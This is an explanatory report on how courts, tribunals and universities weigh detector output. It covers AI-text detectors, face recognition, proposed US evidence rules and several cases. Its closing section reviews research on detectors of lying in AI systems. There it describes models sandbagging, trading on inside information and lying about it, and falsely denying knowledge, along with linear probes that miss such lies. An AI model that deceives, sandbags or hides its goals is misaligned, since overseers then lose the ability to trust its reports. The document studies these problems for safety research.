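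Relative plausibility, a rival theory to probabilism, treats proof as a comparison of explanations and attaches no numbers to them. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) argues that the theories describe the same activity at different levels, with probability describing what a rational fact-finder computes and explanation describing how people do this in practice. The paper compares this to riding a bicycle, which people do without being able to state the physics. If this is right, a juror's preference for a story over a statistic does not show that probability is the wrong standard.

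None of these replies justifies relying on every kind of statistic. Ross finds it implausible that bare statistics are always acceptable, because statistics about race or sex raise separate moral objections. A detector can contain such statistics without its user knowing.

### Traces and profiles

Under Bayes' rule, the yard statistic's 99% is a prior, while a detector's flag is evidence that updates one. No evidence about this particular prisoner is more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent, so the prior stays at 99%. Edward Cheng made a similar point in 2012, when he argued that courts should compare how well each side's story fits the evidence. In the running example, a flag is 85 times as likely if AI wrote the essay as if it did not, so it multiplies the prior odds by 85.

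But a high likelihood ratio does not by itself mean that the evidence concerns the act in question. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which 74% of burglars have a prior conviction, compared with 1% of the population. A prior conviction then has a likelihood ratio of 74 for the claim that the person committed some burglary, rather than a particular one. Even if the ratio were also 74 for a particular burglary, in a city of a million possible suspects a person with a prior conviction would have only about a 1 in 13,500 chance of being the burglar.

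A detector can respond to traces or to profiles. A trace is something the act left behind, such as a fingerprint or the wording of an AI-written essay. A profile is a set of characteristics the suspect shares with people who tend to commit such acts. A detector that responds to traces resembles a measuring instrument, while one that responds to profiles resembles the gatecrasher statistics.

| Detector | What it uses | Trace or profile? |
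|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector | The wording of the disputed essay | Trace, but the wording also reflects the writer's background |
| Face recognition | An image of the culprit | Trace, but lookalikes share the features it measures |
| Imaginary misconduct predictor | The student's course, grades and nationality | Profile |
| COMPAS | Criminal record and an interview | Profile, used to predict an act that has not happened |

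A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, relying partly on a score from COMPAS, the tool whose likelihood ratio Pollanen estimated at 4.3. Loomis raised the usual objection to profiles, that the score described people with similar features, not him. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge also had information about him as an individual. Schmidt and colleagues would not let such a score alone justify a severe sentence, because a man in a high-risk group could fail to reoffend without any special explanation. They would give more weight to a mother's testimony that her son had been getting worse for years.

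That preference may reduce accuracy. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces a century of evidence that statistical rules predict better than experts' judgement, starting with studies of parole in the 1920s. Recht explains that we should expect this only when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the predictions are judged only on average, which is the condition Loomis complained about.

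An AI-text detector's flag is better evidence, since AI's involvement can cause the features the detector measures. But it does not pass all the philosophers' tests. A flag is sensitive to the truth if the detector would not have flagged the essay had the student written it unaided, and that depends on the student. In 2023, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 human-written TOEFL essays, so writing unaided did not protect those writers from being flagged. Smith's test is even harder to pass, because a false positive rate of 1% makes false flags a normal part of how the detector works, and one more needs no special explanation. A flag supported by a confession or the student's saved chatbot conversation is different, because that evidence would need explaining if the student were innocent.

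Many detectors mix traces and profiles, and if a detector is opaque, its users may not be able to tell which it is using. For example, a detector might have learned to recognise second-language writers and flag all their essays and no others, without its users knowing. If those students wrote 60% of the AI-assisted essays in the test collection and 20% of the unassisted ones, its detection rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 20%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 3, so the detector appears to work. Among second-language writers, however, it flags every essay whether or not AI was involved, so the ratio is 1 and a flag is no evidence against any of them.

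A panel can check for profiling by asking for both error rates within the student's own group. If the ratio within that group is well above 1, the detector is responding to something other than membership of the group. It might still be responding to membership of a smaller group within it, so the test can reveal profiling but not rule it out.

Even a detector that uses only traces can be unfair to some groups. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes that nobody should face a higher risk of being wrongly classified because of a protected or socially salient characteristic. The paper connects this principle to people's greater comfort with diagnostic evidence, such as a trace, than with predictive evidence, such as a profile. If writing in a second language makes a student's prose more predictable, and predictable prose causes false flags, then the student's background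 has caused the extra risk, even if the detector had no data about that background.

### The Contraband Detector

Two American legal scholars have debated these ideas using the example of a search warrant, which requires much less proof than a conviction. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines police software that finds homes likely to contain illegal weapons. This "Contraband Detector" uses more than 100 variables and displays an address without giving reasons. When it displays "285 Court St., Apt. 2L", the police ask a judge for a warrant, offering only the fact that the tool is right 80% of the time.

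Brennan-Marquez specifies that the 80% refers to precision, the share of flagged homes that contain weapons. Unlike a detection rate, precision already reflects the base rate. The 80% figure is also well above the 50% that judges in the survey gave on average for probable cause. If probable cause is only a matter of probability, the judge should sign the warrant, and a machine could issue warrants instead.

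Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse. He argues that probable cause requires a plausible explanation that connects the observed facts to wrongdoing and that a judge can compare with the best innocent account. A conclusion can be plausible or probable without being both. A lanky teenager with heart palpitations might reasonably ask a doctor about Marfan syndrome, a rare disorder that would explain both, although he probably does not have it. The Contraband Detector's output is probably correct, but nobody can say which facts it explains.

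His deeper reason is that judges must protect more than accuracy. A tool might select homes by the occupants' religion or political associations, and a judge who sees only an address can't object to that. Having to give reasons also disciplines the police before any case reaches a judge. He would allow a tool's output to be one of the facts in a warrant application, as a drug dog's alert can be, but only if people can understand how the tool produced it.

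Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, accepts much of this account of US law but objects that real detectors, unlike the imaginary machine, are not magic. People can ask the engineers where the training data came from, test the tool on known cases, and change one input at a time to see how the output changes. A judge worried about religion needs to know how it affects the result, and can find out without understanding every calculation.

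Selbst therefore thinks a demand for "an explanation" is too vague, and that an explanation has to answer a particular question. He compares the tool to an anonymous tip. In *Florida v. J.L.*, the US Supreme Court held that a bare tip did not justify stopping a suspect. In *Alabama v. White*, it accepted a tip that police had partly corroborated. In both cases the Court wanted signs that the tip was reliable, but did not require a full account of how the tipster reached his conclusion.

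Human explanations may also contain less reasoning than they appear to. In *United States v. Sokolow*, the Court approved the stop of an air traveller based on six facts, including that he paid $2,100 in $20 bills, checked no luggage and stayed in Miami for only 48 hours after a very long journey. Brennan-Marquez considers this a good example of explanation. Selbst sees a list of factors that together made drug trafficking more likely, which a machine-learning model also produces. He thinks people add the ability to notice a fact that the model lacks. For example, the short trip would have looked more innocent if it had been Super Bowl weekend. But if the model had already used that fact, a judge who adjusted for it would be counting it twice.

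On the question as posed, the judge should not sign, partly because, as Selbst himself points out, the probability would change if the police entered whether the address was a house or an apartment. Suppose that 80 of the last 100 homes the tool flagged were houses, 76 of which contained weapons, and 20 were apartments, 4 of which did. The tool's overall hit rate is 80%, but its rate for apartments is 20%. A judge who knows only the overall rate cannot tell which figure applies to Apartment 2L, and the police could find out by checking their records.

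The two scholars disagree when the tool is better documented. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time for apartments like this one, an audit finds no use of religion or race, and the police have looked for conflicting evidence. Selbst's argument would allow a warrant, while Brennan-Marquez would still want a theory of what happened in the apartment. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, raises the same question about a model that is 80% accurate at predicting which cars carry drugs. Berman notes that courts have consistently found such statistics insufficiently individualised when people produced them. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, considers whether that objection also applies to algorithms and does not share the unease.

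The answer should depend partly on what information the tool uses. If it detects traces of weapons, as a chemical sensor might, an innocent occupant can usually avoid a search by not keeping weapons. If it relies on the neighbourhood, the occupant's age and the neighbours' criminal records, an innocent person who fits the profile can do little to avoid searches, perhaps repeated ones. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. An 80% hit rate does not show how the searches that find nothing are distributed. If most of them fall on the same few buildings, the residents have a complaint that greater accuracy would reduce but not remove.

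## What do courts and tribunals require of a detector's output?

In a US trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence, so a detector's output may have to pass a reliability test before anyone weighs it against a standard of proof. University panels seldom have this separate stage, so the people judging the student usually see the score even if the detector is poor. Courts may later review a panel's decision, but mainly to check that the university acted rationally and followed its own rules.

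### From a lie detector to *Daubert*

The American test for expert evidence began with a 1923 case about a lie detector. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted to call a psychologist who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. It held that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field, and that the blood pressure test had not.

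In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced that test in federal courts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Court told trial judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. They should consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether its field accepts it. A method can do badly on one of these and still be admissible. Some states, including New York, still use the 1923 test.

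Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets out four requirements for expert testimony. The party that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all of them. The right-hand column suggests what each would mean for an AI-text detector.

| Requirement of Rule 702 | Applied to a flagged essay |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury | The expert can explain what the score does and doesn't show about who wrote the essay |
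| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | The examiner ran the complete, correct file, and it was long enough |
| (c) Reliable principles and methods produced it | Independent tests have measured both error rates on enough texts |
| (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application to the case | Those tests covered similar essays, with the same version and threshold |

Requirements (c) and (d) roughly correspond to PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied. A detector with excellent published results could meet (c) and still fail (d) if nobody had tested it on essays like the one in dispute.

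In Rule 702, "more likely than not" applies to the reliability of the testimony, not the truth of the accusation. A judge can admit a flag that raises the probability of guilt only a little, and the jury must still decide whether all the evidence together meets the standard of proof. The rule also sets no maximum error rate. A 5% false positive rate might be acceptable for one kind of evidence and far too high for another, depending on what the expert claims.

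### Output without an expert

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, but a prosecutor could instead call the employee who uploaded a photograph to face recognition software and printed the result. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence, describes such a witness in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) as someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. If an expert relied on the software, the trial judge would have to examine its reliability under Rule 702. It is unclear whether the judge must do so when the employee testifies, so a party might face less scrutiny by calling a less qualified witness.

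The other rules of evidence do not fill the gap. The hearsay rule excludes many statements made outside court because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but Furman's committee thinks it probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine a program at all. The authenticity rules require a party to show that an item is what the party claims, and the threshold is low. One of them lets a qualified person certify a computer record in writing instead of testifying. A certificate can show that a printout came from face-matching software, but not that the match is correct.

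Lawyers disagree about how often this happens. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice told the committee in May 2026 that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She explained that a program that copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches those contents for patterns or infers relationships between people does work that an expert would normally do. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley (not the Roth who studied leakage), added that a judge could currently admit such a tool's conclusions through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

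### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's proposed solution is a new rule, Rule 707. The first draft, published for comment in August 2025, covered "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. If Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave the same conclusion, the machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The law firm Proskauer cites the committee's example of an AI report, offered in a malpractice case, that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

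The main argument for the rule is that a conclusion should not face a weaker test merely because no qualified person vouches for it. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

Of the 59 written comments on the draft that arrived by the deadline in February 2026, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint was that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the rule could impose stricter tests on location data and surveillance footage that courts admit routinely. Others feared that only wealthy parties could afford the experts needed to analyse a complex system.

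According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association said the rule was redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Department of Justice also preferred no new rule and thought judges could already demand an expert. A careful judge may do so, but Roth argued that nothing clearly requires it.

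*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), by the legal advocacy group WLF, shared the aim of keeping unreliable evidence from juries but objected that the proposed rule would let in more of it. Other critics warned more specifically that the rule could become a recognised route for presenting AI evidence without an expert. This was a fair criticism of the first draft, which did not say whether an expert was normally necessary.

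In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one critic argued that Rule 702 is worded for human experts and that the committee should write separate standards for machines. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that an expert often presents a machine's output, and the same output would then have to meet both sets of standards.

The revised draft addresses several of these objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated and requires notice to the other side. It also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with an exception for facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing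 validation tests.

An explanatory note lists factors for a judge to consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the output is reproducible.

The committee decided on 7 May 2026 to delay publishing the revised draft and consult technical experts and lawyers first. It reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, which met in June. Furman's report presented the delay as already decided and contained no request for a vote, although Proskauer describes the Standing Committee as sending the rule back. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

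LexVisio gives 15 October 2026 as the date of the conference. The committee planned one panel of AI experts, partly to help it define its terms, and another of civil and criminal litigators to describe what they saw in court. The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about fabricated evidence. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because of the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. If the committee revives the rule, the revised text will need a second round of public comment. For now, judges have to work with Rule 702 and the rules on authenticity.

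### Claims that a recording is fake

The committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), for disputes about deepfakes. At present, a party can usually get a video before a jury by calling a witness who recognises the people in it. That is weak protection against a deepfake, which someone may have made so that viewers would recognise a person who was never there.

Under the draft rule, a party who claims that AI fabricated a recording must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the party succeeds, the other side must convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Without the first step, a party could call any genuine recording a deepfake and force the other side to prove that it is authentic.

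Shapiro asked how anyone could pass the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty but suggested that other evidence could point to fabrication, such as which device the file came from. He also told the committee that even the companies that develop AI tools cannot reliably detect what those tools fabricate.

A detector's output could still contribute alongside other evidence. Suppose a flag from a deepfake detector has a likelihood ratio of 20. If 2% of recordings of this kind are fake, the flag raises the probability of fabrication to only 29%, so it would be hard to justify a finding on the flag alone. If suspicious facts about the file had already raised the probability to 20%, the same flag would raise it to 83%.

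In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who responded had encountered a challenge to evidence as a deepfake. The survey does not measure how many exhibits are fake, since a successful fake may go unchallenged, and 55% of the judges did not respond. Members of the committee disagreed about whether to wait for more cases. Some pointed out that courts have long dealt with forgeries and that presenting fabricated evidence is a crime. Furman replied that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to a jury.

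### How an accused person can contest a machine

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, so the defence can usually cross-examine a laboratory analyst whose report prosecutors rely on. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert told the jury about drug tests that an absent analyst had done. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not avoid the right by presenting the analyst's statements as the basis for the expert's opinion. Furman reports that lower courts are split on whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it, and that most seem to think an expert may not.

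Lower courts have generally held that a defendant's right to confront witnesses does not extend to a machine's own output, because a machine is not a witness. A defendant can therefore confront the examiner who judged that two faces match, but not the software that chose the candidate face. The right also does not apply in university hearings.

Roth challenged this approach in a 2017 article, *Machine Testimony*. Cross-examination helps show whether a witness is lying, speaking unclearly, misremembering or mistaken about what they saw. Roth argues that machines can mislead in comparable ways, for example if a designer builds in a false result, if the output is ambiguous, or if the data or the analysis is faulty. Questioning a machine in court would achieve nothing, so she proposes other safeguards, such as giving the defence access before trial to test the machine, disclosing its earlier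 outputs, calling its designers to testify, and warning juries about its weaknesses. She also argues that the constitutional right should sometimes cover machines.

US courts have disagreed about whether defendants may examine the source code of software used to produce evidence against them. Martell Chubbs asked for the code of TrueAllele, the program that calculated the likelihood ratio for the DNA evidence in his case. The trial judge ordered its disclosure, but in 2015 a California appeals court reversed the order, accepting the developer's claim that the code was a trade secret. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court allowed the defence in *State v. Pickett* to examine TrueAllele's code if it kept the code confidential.

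The same disagreement exists over face recognition. In 2018 a Florida appeals court rejected Willie Lynch's complaint that prosecutors had not given him the photographs of the other candidates from a search of FACES, the system later used in Robert Dillon's case. In 2023 a New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, accused of robbery, details of the search that had identified him, including the software's error rates, any edits to the photograph and the list of other candidates. That list is particularly useful to a defendant because it shows how many other men the software found similar.

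Being able to test a machine-learning detector is often more useful than having its code, since the code and weights contain no readable reasons. Suppose a student supplies ten essays written under supervision, and the detector flags three of them. If its false positive rate for this student were 1% and its errors were independent, the chance of three or more false flags would be about 1 in 9,000. The 1% figure is therefore almost certainly wrong for this student. A rate of 30% would reduce the likelihood ratio of a flag from 85 to 2.8. Davis notes that Turnitin shows its AI result to instructors but not to students, so a student would normally need the university's help to run this test.

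Under the explanatory note to Rule 707, judges would consider whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can get access to the system, for example through research licences. If a developer's contract forbids outsiders from testing a detector, the published error rates are harder to challenge and deserve less trust.

The note is less definite about opaque models. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. Nobody can fully explain an individual result from a large neural network, and almost every developer has some validation study, so the exception could apply more often than the rule.

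In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin argue that criminal courts should generally require models whose reasoning people can follow, because such models can be just as accurate. Their argument is strongest for tools that use a short table of facts, such as a defendant's age and criminal record. It is harder to apply to tools that analyse faces or prose, where the most accurate detectors are usually neural networks. For these, the better protection is probably to test the detector rigorously under conditions like those of the case and give the defence a real opportunity to repeat the test.

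### Orion Newby's essay

Disputes about student essays usually reach a court only after the university has decided them, and the court's task is then narrower. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled a misconduct finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student at a private university in New York. Justice Randy Sue Marber of the state's Supreme Court, which is a trial court, could not retry the case, but she could review whether the university's decision had a rational basis and whether the university had substantially followed its own rules.

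Newby, who is autistic, had help with a history essay in November 2024 from a tutor in his support programme. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby told Oelze that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but that AI had not written the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, which both reported a 0% chance of AI authorship. The university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, recorded a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop.

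The first of Marber's several reasons for annulling the decision was an email that Oelze sent to Newby the day after the ruling against Newby. Oelze wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. He advised Newby to tell Lacombe that he disagreed and that the essay "was not written with AI". Marber held that the email at least undermined the original accusation, leaving the university's decision without a valid basis. However, Oelze could also have been suggesting how Newby should state his case, without conceding that it was true.

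The other reasons were procedural and are more useful to other universities. Adelphi's code of conduct entitled students to an adviser of their choice, but Newby did not get one. The code also required a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a finding based on a preponderance of the relevant information, but Lacombe did not consider the results from the other two detectors. Lacombe had told Newby that a group of faculty members reviewed the evidence. Lacombe both issued the original decision and handled the appeal, which Marber thought made the right of appeal meaningless. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but Marber found nothing in the conduct code that excluded such cases.

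The judge ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She held that it should have considered the two clean results, but she did not decide whether they were right, whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, or who wrote the essay. Clean results from weak detectors may prove little. The decision does not bind other courts, and a university whose code promised students less might have won on some of these points.

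### Flags with and without other evidence

University panels often reject cases that rest on a detector alone. Davis reports that 33% of the AI-use cases before Washington State University's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" findings because the accuser had submitted an AI detection result without supporting evidence. The university does not allow a detector to be the only support for a misconduct case, and Davis also tells instructors that a suspicion of AI use is not enough.

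The 33% is not a false positive rate, because the boards found that the evidence was inadequate, and some of those students may have used AI. The figure also leaves out accusations that students accepted without a hearing. It shows that many instructors brought cases the university's own policy could not support. Those cases put innocent students through hearings and probably let some guilty ones go unpunished.

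The evidence was much stronger in a Dubai case. Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, reports that a university dismissed a law student after an investigator concluded that AI had generated parts of his thesis and that he had copied material without proper acknowledgement. He sued for reinstatement and 100,000 dirhams in compensation, arguing that AI detection software could not provide conclusive evidence. A court-appointed expert then found inaccurate or invented legal references in the thesis, including judgments that did not exist.

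Dubai's Court of Cassation, the emirate's highest ordinary court, rejected the student's final appeal on 29 October 2026. It held that doubts about AI detectors did not invalidate the other evidence. The student also objected that the expert had gone beyond the assigned task by examining the references, but the court considered the references relevant to the integrity of the work.

The false references were good corroboration because a formulaic writing style, which may cause a false flag, does not explain why a student would cite a judgment that never existed. Inventing a source is also misconduct whoever or whatever wrote the sentence, so the university could justify a penalty even if the detector was wrong. A careless student might copy a false reference from somewhere else, but that explanation becomes less plausible with each additional false reference.

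### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

The requirement for other evidence has constitutional force when police make an arrest. In the Kentucky case *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal judge wrote that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest. Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech reports that police arrested Osorio in 2024 and that prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

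Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law, and argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused him immunity at this stage. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Osorio must still prove that the detective relied on the match alone.

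The warrant did not settle the matter in Kilmer's favour. Meredith wrote that there was "good reason" to think nobody would have issued it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. This reasoning applies the same principle as the proposed evidence rules, but at the earlier warrant stage, since a judge cannot assess a face match without knowing about it.

According to the complaint, Florence's own policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. The Kentucky ruling does not settle how much corroboration is enough. If a match has a 9% chance of being right, as in the search of a million faces, police would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to raise that chance to 50%, the average figure the surveyed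 judges gave for probable cause.

### England and the European Union

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer worked properly. The presumption helped the Post Office prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches, based on shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting software. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed convictions in bulk. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was then still in force. The presumption does not establish that a detector's flag is correct, because detectors produce false flags even when the software works as intended.

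The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tool before it produces any evidence. It classes AI systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence as high-risk, along with polygraphs and similar tools. Developers of such systems must use suitably representative data, state how accurate the system is, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a face recognition search of recorded footage. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for police tools. The Act leaves the admissibility of the output to national law.

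## How can a detector of lying in AI systems be checked when the truth is unknown?

A university can test an AI-text detector on essays written before ChatGPT existed, because it knows that people wrote them. Researchers who build detectors of lying in AI systems have no comparable set of examples they can be sure about. They can easily get a language model to say something false, but whether it lied depends on what it believed and what it was trying to do, and a transcript doesn't record either of these.

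Some of these deception detectors analyse the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. Others use only text, such as by having a second language model judge the conversation. Developers want these detectors because a model that concealed a harmful goal might pass every ordinary test of its behaviour. A developer could use a working detector's output when deciding whether to trust or release a model.

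### How a linear probe works

The deception detector that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which scores a model's internal activity with a weighted sum. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build a detector from these activations.

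The researchers start with simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They feed each statement to the model as if it were the model's own reply, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The reply is identical both times, so any difference in the model's activations on it comes from the instruction. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true.

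They then record the activations at one layer and fit a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest way is to subtract the honest average from the deceptive average. Suppose each reply's activations were only two numbers, averaging (1, 2) for honest replies and (3, 1) for deceptive ones. The direction is (2, −1), so a reply's score is twice its first number minus its second. The average honest reply scores 0 and the average deceptive reply scores 5. Natarajan and colleagues instead use logistic regression, which chooses the weights the same way logistic calibration does.

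The researchers score a new answer by averaging the probe's scores across its tokens. They usually set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of a model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. The false positive rate is therefore 1% for everyday conversation, but it may be higher for honest answers to more unusual questions.

### A detection rate of 96%

The best-known test of this method is in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained a probe on simple facts, as above, and tested it on quite different scenarios. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of their test sets, which cover role-play, two versions of an insider trading story, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In the insider trading story, the model plays a trading bot that receives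 a tip it is not allowed to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, the original paper reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the detector scores whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73%. The corrected threshold must have been higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

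The probe also flagged some completely honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues describe follow-up work in which probes of this kind often flagged fiction and harmless role-play, so the probes may partly be detecting creative writing. In their own tests on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, a probe trained using the original honest and deceptive instructions had an AUC of 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so this probe tended to score honest answers higher than lies.

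Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance. Across ten test sets, the original wording had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Picking the best wording separately for each set raised the average to 0.797, but they used the test results to pick, so some of that gain is probably luck. Probes trained and tested on the same set had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so cross-validation within any of those nine would have made them look like almost perfect lie detectors.

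### What makes a false statement a lie?

The test answers labelled as lies may also not be lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. To label an answer as strategic deception, a researcher has to know the model's beliefs and goals.

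Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. This works fairly well for animals. We know roughly what a hungry dog wants, so we can infer from its actions where it thinks the food is. But we are unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs. In a plain conversation, the model also only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, we have no other actions from which to infer which statement it believes.

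Misleading behaviour can also be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Its owner could test whether it is trying to fool them by looking sceptical and seeing if it changes tactics. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name without aiming to mislead her. A detector that catches such reflexes might miss planned deception.

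Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a deception detector works on strategic deception, so a developer would have little justification for basing an expensive decision, such as halting a release, on its output. They do not claim that detectors fail, and they think the difficulties of testing them can be overcome. They also assess several substitutes for ground truth.

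### Facts the model knows

One substitute is to ignore intentions and look only for statements the model believes to be false. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and counts a claim as the model's belief if the model asserts it consistently when under no pressure to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven sets, produced by four openly available models. On most of the sets, linear probes with the usual 1% threshold did little better than chance. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall.

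The hardest set contains hazardous questions that a model claims it can't answer, although it has answered them correctly elsewhere. On answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUC of 0.12. The judge could not detect these lies either, because a lie and an honest answer can have the same wording. For example, Llama's answer "I do not know the answer." was a lie 78 times and honest 112 times.

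A detector could still score well on this set without detecting lies. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and Al Zami and colleagues calculate that checking only whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916.

They therefore built a probe from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The probe separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. This is encouraging, but the two lists of questions also differed in style, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each set, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

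The labels also depend on an answer key, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the hazardous questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer in it. In another *Liars' Bench* set built from these questions, an automated check disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A bad key does not always make the label wrong, because a model can lie about something it is mistaken about. But if a model's usual answer matches a wrong key, the model may have been guessing.

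A larger limitation is that developers don't need a detector for questions with known answers. They worry more about lies concerning a model's own goals, where they have no answer key and asking the model may not reveal the truth. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a hidden objective, and it said yes. It also confessed to four behaviours that nobody had trained into it, in answer to 7 or 8 of 40 questions about each. Two newer Qwen models, from Alibaba, made such false confessions at most once per behaviour.

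### Models told to lie

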